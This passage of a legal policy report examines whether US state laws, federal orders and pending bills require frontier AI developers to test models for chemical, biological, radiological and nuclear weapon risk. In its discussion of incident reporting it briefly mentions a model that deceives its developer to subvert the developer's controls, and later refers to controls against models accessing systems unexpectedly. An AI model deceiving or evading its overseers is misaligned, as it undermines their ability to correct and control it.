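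Section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, so a victim could still sue the developer for negligence, and a published assessment that had identified the danger would be useful evidence. This gives a developer some reason to act on what it finds. But a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for most of the people the law is meant to protect, and ARI's criticism is correct about the minimum SB 53 requires.

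A defender of the law could argue that the legislature had no limit to set because nobody has agreed on how much CBRN risk is acceptable. New York's legislature avoided this problem in its first RAISE Act by banning the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, but it later removed the ban.

### New York's two RAISE Acts

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025. A chapter amendment, New York's term for a law that revises a recently signed one, replaced it in March 2026. The New York State Senate (2026) printed the replacement as a bill in January. The bill follows SB 53 closely, and its section headings match those the Senate lists in the state's online code. The table compares the replacement with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

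| | Version signed in December 2025 | Version that applies from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
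| Tests | Developer must describe its testing procedure in detail | Developer must describe in detail how it handles thresholds and assessments |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the test | No specific rule |
| Release | Banned at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban based on risk |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

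The first version would have required developers, before releasing a model, to implement a protocol describing how they tested whether it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included harm from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. The testing procedure would also have had to cover whether someone could raise the risk by modifying the model or combining it with other software. Developers would still have chosen the tests, so the act did not reach level 4, but they could not have relied on an argument from the model's size or training data instead of testing.

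The ban on release resembled level 6, except that the developer judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable and did not need anyone's permission to proceed. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, but would have had to notice the problem first. The act gave the attorney general access to the safety protocol on request, but no express right to see the test records.

The ban was also narrower for harm inflicted by another person, which counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it. Most CBRN attacks would involve another person, so a developer could have raised this defence in most cases. The defence would have been strongest where the attacker could have obtained the same help elsewhere.

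The replacement dropped the testing procedure, the test records and the release ban, but it lowered the casualty threshold and added regular summaries of assessments of internal use. It also changed which companies the main duties cover, so a start-up that spends heavily on training but earns little no longer counts as a large developer.

### How New York differs from California

New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A framework that promised to "evaluate CBRN risks as appropriate" might pass in California, but New York's attorney general could argue that it lacks detail. "Handles" also suggests what the developer does, while "approaches" could describe a general attitude. Neither wording requires a particular test. A developer that publishes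 one framework for both states will presumably write it to meet New York's stricter wording.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's shorter deadline has little effect on CBRN testing, because both laws define incidents mainly as harm that has already happened, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. A developer that discovers before release that its model can help make a nerve agent does not have to report that finding under these rules.

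New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office cannot refuse it because of a CBRN test result. Operating without a current statement can lead to a penalty of $1,000 a day.

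The office may also issue rules, whereas California's law lets its own agency do so only for federal standards on incident reporting. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably require developers to disclose which CBRN tests they ran and under what conditions. Requiring them to run a specific test would be much harder to justify, because the statute's examples all concern information rather than testing.

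### What Illinois's auditors must check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that its annual audits take it significantly further than the California and New York laws. At least one tracker, Digital Policy Alert, classifies the law under "testing requirement" in *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), but the enacted text does not support that classification.

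Under section 10(d) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Section 10 requires developers to write and follow a framework, publish transparency reports and avoid false statements, so the auditor has to check whether the developer ran the CBRN tests it promised. The section does not require the auditor to test the model or decide whether it is safe.

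The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's method and the information reviewed. The developer must provide all materials that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. For a CBRN test, an auditor could compare the commitments in the framework with test logs, dates and results, but the act gives the auditor no express right to run the model.

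Section 10 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section must consider whether the developer had reasonable grounds for its statements. If the developer claims that a model offers no meaningful uplift, the auditor will need to look at the evidence for that claim but will not need to repeat the tests.

The auditor must also decide whether the developer's document counts as a framework. Illinois uses California's definition of the term, so an auditor who finds no protocol for assessing CBRN risk will have to say whether the omission is a violation or a lawful choice, possibly before any court has ruled on the question.

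To protect the auditor's independence, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but that expertise need not cover biology, chemistry or nuclear science. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as in financial auditing, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. As a partial safeguard, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

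The act's duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The rest of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions the disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections as the parts that start in 2027. The sections on transparency reports, false statements and incidents don't set a later date, so on the text they also apply from 1 January 2027.

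In 2027, Illinois will require transparency reports to summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but it will not yet require developers to have a framework. This gap should make little difference to large developers, because California already requires them to have one, and a document written for California appears to satisfy the Illinois definition.

Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. The act does not set a common format, but if developers used similar ones, researchers could compare CBRN results across companies with software instead of reading long system cards. Results from different tests would still be hard to compare.

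### California's new rules for auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks (enacted text in *SB 813*, 2026, from the bill-tracking service GovBuddy). Auditors applying for recognition must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

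Under section 8898.4(a)(3), no one who develops, deploys or operates an AI model has to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A California State Senate press release from Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The law's operative sections do not mention CBRN weapons, and the agency could recognise an auditor with no expertise in them.

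An earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI models, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. One set would have covered compliance with existing law, and a more demanding set would have covered safety beyond what that law requires. The enacted law has no such commission.

SB 813 does give developers a mild incentive to test. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might therefore pay for a CBRN assessment, hoping it would help in court. But an audit that found problems would presumably be relevant too, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning one.

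AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and give each client a signed report. SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits also check procedures. If California later made audits compulsory for frontier developers, it would already have rules for the auditors.

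### How a state could enforce these duties

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties in each state. Members of the public, such as a biosecurity group that spotted a missing CBRN test, can complain but cannot enforce the frameworks directly. To prove a breach, the attorney general would normally need to compare the developer's published promises with what it actually did, which is mostly not public.

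Employees could fill that gap. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes people who run CBRN tests. These staff can tell the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law, for instance by skipping a promised test. New York's article has no equivalent section, though other laws may protect whistleblowers there.

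Readers will learn little about testing from the official reports that these laws require. California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year from 1 January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and Illinois's emergency management agency from 2029. Their figures on incidents will be anonymous and combined, and a skipped CBRN test does not count as an incident. California's attorney general must also publish combined figures on whistleblower reports from 2027, which could show whether employees are using the system. The published audits in Illinois should be more informative, because each one will cover a named company.

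The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. Repeat violations cost up to $3 million each in New York and Illinois, while California's limit stays at $1 million. None of the laws specifies how to count violations, so releasing a model without three promised tests could be one violation or three. For most large developers, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

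### Where each law falls on the six levels

The placements below are based on the wording of each law. They show the minimum a developer must do, though its own framework may commit it to more.

| Law | When it applies | Least that it requires on CBRN risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Write and follow protocols for assessing the risk, and publish summaries | 3 |
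| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Repealed | Test by a method of the developer's choice, and do not release at unreasonable risk | Between 3 and 4, with a weak form of 6 |
| New York RAISE Act, current version | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, in more detail | 3 |
| Illinois SB 315, first year | From 1 January 2027 | Publish summaries of assessments made under any existing framework | 2 |
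| Illinois SB 315, full duties | From 1 January 2028 | Much the same as California, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | 3, with part of 5 |
| California SB 813 | From 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 2028 | Nothing | None |
| California AB 1405 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Nothing for developers | None |

Illinois only partly meets level 5 because the third party checks the company's conduct and does not run a CBRN test. Congress could preempt all of these laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

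## Does United States federal law now require any CBRN testing?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute, regulation or executive order appears to require developers to test their models for CBRN risk. The federal government came closest between October 2023 and January 2025, when an executive order required companies to report the results of certain tests. The arrangements that followed are voluntary, and the main one concerns hacking rather than weapons. The government can use export controls to take a model off the market. It did this to one model in June 2026, apparently because of that model's hacking ability.

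### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its power over private companies came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully ignores a demand under the act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general models that could pose a serious security risk. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The order also set a temporary compute threshold of 10^26 training operations, which California and New York later adopted. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological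 sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a small specialised model could still be dangerous.

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft and how the models performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance. Until NIST had written that guidance, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in several areas, including whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

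This wording required companies to report test results but not to run tests. A company that had asked biologists to probe its model for help with pathogens had to report what they found, but a company that had never done so could answer that it had no results. The passage also named only biological weapons, although the definition covered all four CBRN risks. The order therefore reached level 2, with disclosure to the government instead of the public.

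Once NIST had finished its guidance, a lawyer could have argued that the order in effect required testing, because a company can hardly report how its model performed in tests based on that guidance without running them. But NIST's guidance on misuse risk was still a draft when the order ended, so the question was never settled.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model above the 10^26 threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal did not list any tests that a company had to run.

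The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*. The entry also classes the order as applying mainly to the government, which is true of most of its provisions but not of the reporting duty.

### The order of June 2026

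Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its official text (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Section 3, on frontier models, directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. A model that could guide a novice through growing a virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

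The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. This access comes before the model goes to "trusted partners", a selected group that gets early access, so it may end well before the public release. The order does not limit the government to cyber tests, so agencies could test a model for biological risk if the developer agreed, but the order does not direct them to.

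The order imposes duties only on federal officials and agencies. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that provision covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

An earlier draft was more ambitious, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Trump withdrew it because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

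### The unpublished framework

The framework was due by 1 August 2026, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's confirmation that it was complete. That week, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

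The few details available suggest that the framework focuses on hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing that ability alone. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (Blaze Media, 2026), citing three unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Axios, reports that the framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, but exempts open models, which anyone can download. If that is right, the exemption would matter for CBRN risk, because people who download a model can often remove its safeguards.

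Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra, but he was not required to disclose this. The government may therefore be testing some models for biological risk without the public knowing, although the order gives no reason to assume so. A secret test that a company agreed to would still not be a legal requirement.

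Some of the secrecy seems unnecessary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption that needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Developers could similarly learn what triggers a review without seeing the test. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessment by research centres that the government already funds. Both criticisms would also apply to a classified CBRN test.

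### Export controls as a licence in practice

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS says the directive blocked non-US citizens, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it removed the models from public access altogether. Both accounts can be true, because US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a company that cannot check every user's citizenship may have to shut everyone out. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy.

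The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind Commerce's export licences. Under its regulations, Commerce can tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, and it can attach conditions to that licence. In principle, it could require a CBRN test as a condition. That would bring a model close to level 6, though the duty would come from the licence and would not apply to other developers. The Center for American Progress mentions no such condition and attributes the government's concern about Mythos to the model's hacking ability.

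The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary system now works as a licensing regime. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The argument plausibly describes how companies now behave, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose its products for weeks has good reason to cooperate.

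But it does not establish a legal duty to test. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, and no published rule sets the standard a model must meet for approval. Even if government approval is now necessary in practice, there is no public evidence that it depends on CBRN test results.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. It was recently renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

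Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, for joint research on their capabilities and risks. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biological capabilities, hacking and software development, but not radiological or nuclear capabilities.

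CAISI's formal remit is wider. When the Commerce Department reorganised it in 2025, the department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have expertise in all four CBRN fields. Under the plan, CAISI is to do this in partnership with developers, but they are not required to take part.

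No statute lets CAISI demand access to a model or penalise a company that refuses. *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting, says labs can "walk away at any time". An agreement may contain enforceable terms, such as confidentiality, but they bind the company only because it signed. However, if a developer promises CAISI tests in its SB 53 framework, California law requires it to keep that promise.

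CAISI's small size also limits what it can check. The Associated Press puts its annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Third Way puts it at $15 million. CAISI also has no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its research, so the lack of a public CBRN result for a recent model does not mean no test took place.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could soften findings on subjects such as biological weapons. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

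### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers of controls and audits. The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The summary does not mention radiological or nuclear threats.

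This monitoring does not test what a model can do. The summary also lists risk reviews and third-party evaluations among the commitments. Those could include a CBRN test, but the summary does not identify one that companies must run.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

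The companies also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would introduce technical controls on their models. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that the controls will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. Their stated purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", wording also quoted by CNA. This purpose concerns what a model might do on its own rather than uplift.

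A company that signs the accord does not face a fine for breaking it, but its promises could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer for negligence might therefore point to the accord. Federal law also bans deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that advertised biosecurity controls it did not have. Neither kind of legal action would turn the accord into a duty to run CBRN tests.

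In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials coordinating federal policy on AI. The group has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It must also deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be in February 2027. The report could recommend CBRN testing but could not by itself require it.

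### Laws on weapons and secret knowledge

Some older federal laws restrict CBRN knowledge and weapons but do not require anyone to test AI models. These laws may still give developers a reason to find out what their models can reveal.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data can include nuclear weapon design information that a private person worked out without seeing any government secrets. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a court to temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author said he had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

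Using only public training data therefore does not guarantee that a developer can lawfully share everything its model outputs about nuclear weapons. But the act's main criminal provision on disclosure requires an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or reason to believe that the information will have that effect. It is unclear how this provision would apply to an AI model's answer, which no employee chose or read.

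Export controls raise a similar problem for other weapons. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information controlled by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules cover military technology, including some chemical and biological agents and nuclear weapons. A foreign user could obtain such information through an ordinary chat service without access to the model itself. The rules exclude information in the public domain, which creates a difficulty for developers similar to the one posed by SB 53's exclusion for public information. Developers must not export controlled information without permission, and testing is one way to find out whether their model might do so, but the rules don't require it.

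Criminal law also covers each type of CBRN weapon. The table summarises the most relevant offences.

| Provision | Weapon | Main conduct it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Biological | Knowingly developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation do so |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Chemical | Knowingly developing, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping anyone do so |
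| 18 U.S.C. 2332h | Radiological | Knowingly making, possessing or using a weapon that releases dangerous radiation |
| 42 U.S.C. 2122 | Nuclear | Knowingly taking part in the development, manufacture or possession of an atomic weapon |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Any weapon of mass destruction | Teaching or sharing how to make one, with the intent that someone use the information in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to |

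All of these offences depend on what the accused knew or intended. A developer knows that some of its millions of users may have bad intentions, but that is very different from knowing that a particular user is building a weapon. So these laws put little pressure on a developer to test before release. A developer might even see a reason not to test, since the results would be evidence of what it knew, but avoiding tests for that reason would be risky because courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

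### Defence authorization acts

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act for almost every fiscal year. These acts set policy for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. They often carry unrelated measures because they are among the few bills that Congress reliably passes. A testing provision could therefore appear in one without attracting much notice.

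The AI provisions in recent National Defense Authorization Acts mainly address the Department of Defense itself. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs the department to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses. A developer that wants to sell to the department may have to cooperate with such an assessment, but this requirement does not oblige developers that sell only to the public to test their models.

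An instruction to an agency to study or test models for biological risk would not by itself bind developers either. The agency could test publicly available models, but it would need the developer's consent or a separate legal power to examine an unreleased one. A reader can tell whom a CBRN provision in one of these acts binds by checking whether the word "shall" applies to an official or a company. Each act runs to more than a thousand pages, so ruling out such a provision with certainty would require searching the enacted texts, including the intelligence acts that Congress often attaches to them.

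The act for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished in mid-November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* also reports that negotiators were still working on a final text. Any AI testing provisions in the drafts are therefore not yet law.

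## Which bills in Congress would make testing compulsory?

Two bills pending in early December 2026 would make developers submit their most capable models to government tests. They are the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate and the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives. Under a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, licensed private assessors would judge how the largest developers handle catastrophic risk, but the bill would not itself prescribe a CBRN test. Senators are working on two more plans, neither of which has published bill text.

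Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. S. 5616, which would have set cybersecurity standards and penalties for developers of frontier models, lapsed in the same way in January 2025.

### A testing programme at the Energy Department

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation programme, and every developer of a covered system would have to take part. Developers would also have to hand over material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request.

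The Department of Energy is a sensible choice for testing weapons risks because it includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which helped Anthropic test its models. The programme would offer "standardized and classified testing", use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a report on the risks it found.

Section 4(b) would ban deployment only by a developer that had failed to take part in testing or to supply what the department asked for. If a developer did both, the bill would not stop it from releasing a model, even one that testers found could guide them through making a nerve agent. The fine for not taking part would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

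The bill's stated purpose is to gather evidence for later legislation. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years.

The bill does not mention CBRN weapons. The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. The department could reasonably read that to include help with a biological weapon. It is less clear whether an American acting alone, with no political aim, would count as an adversary of the government.

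The bill requires developers to "participate" in the programme, but the programme only has to "offer" tests, so a developer could argue that it may supply information but decline a test. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the bill's purpose.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, notes that the bill provides no new funding. It calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers face penalties for withholding information, even though the department gets no formal power to regulate them. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

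### Access for the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to share information about training, safety tests and release plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

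The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* lists the same three kinds of weapon. Leaving out nuclear weapons is odd, because they are the field where the government has the most knowledge that outsiders lack.

The agency would have 30 days to complete a review and could extend that period once by another 30 days. If it finished in time, the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If it missed the deadline, the developer could proceed with the release.

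Under a licence, a developer would have to wait for approval. The 60-day limit protects developers from delays at the NSA, but it also makes the safety check depend on the agency's staffing. If the NSA had a backlog, developers could proceed after 60 days without a completed review. The limit is also too short for a laboratory trial with human participants, so the NSA would have to rely on benchmarks and red-teaming. Because the agency specialises in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, it would need to borrow biologists and chemists even for those tests.

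This bill comes closest to level 6, where release depends on the test result. MeriTalk's account mentions no penalties. The House has referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

### Licensed assessors and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. It names all four CBRN risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, but where California requires help with a weapon to be expert-level, the bill covers any help "that is not publicly available", so quite basic advice could count.

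The duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer of a frontier model | Size, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Write, follow and publish a framework; hire a yearly auditor to check compliance with it |
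| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The bill would treat large developers much as the Illinois law does, with a level 3 duty to assess and a compliance audit that partly meets level 5. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If the Under Secretary required every framework to include a particular virology test, the duty would rise to level 4 without another vote in Congress. Developers would probably challenge such a rule, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

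The licensed assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, go further than the Illinois auditors. An applicant for a licence must submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The Under Secretary can convene expert panels to advise on licences for particular risks, such as biological weapons. Once hired, an assessor may demand access to the developer's records, staff and systems. "Systems" presumably includes the model, so an assessor could run its own CBRN tests, though the bill does not require this.

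The assessor reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It assesses whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model that gave real help with pathogens could pass if the assessor expected it to speed up medical progress enough. The assessor can recommend corrective action, and the developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do. The penalty clause does not cover refusing to follow a recommendation.

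An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring ten years in prison. Other breaches of the main duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

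These orders are weaker than a release condition, because the government has to act to stop a launch. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that a planned launch makes a biological risk impending, while the developer would reply that nobody is known to be preparing an attack.

Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under Section 8, it could do so again only if it gave a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

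As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors from both parties as of mid-November.

### Two Senate plans without a text

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, is negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reported in September, citing Reuters, that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Cruz has said the talks concern biological and nuclear threats, among other things.

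The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is not part of those talks. On 7 October she published a six-point framework under which NIST would write standards for frontier models. Government and third-party testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. An aide told Roll Call that later negotiations would determine the penalties, civil or criminal. The framework is a change of approach for Cantwell, who had earlier co-sponsored S. 3952, a bill in the current Congress for voluntary standards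 and evaluation tools.

### The proposals compared

The levels of the last two proposals are provisional, because a published text could change them.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | "Covered foundation models" | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Frontier models, including open ones |
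| Who tests | Energy Department | NSA | Developer, then a licensed assessor for the largest | In dispute | Government and third parties |
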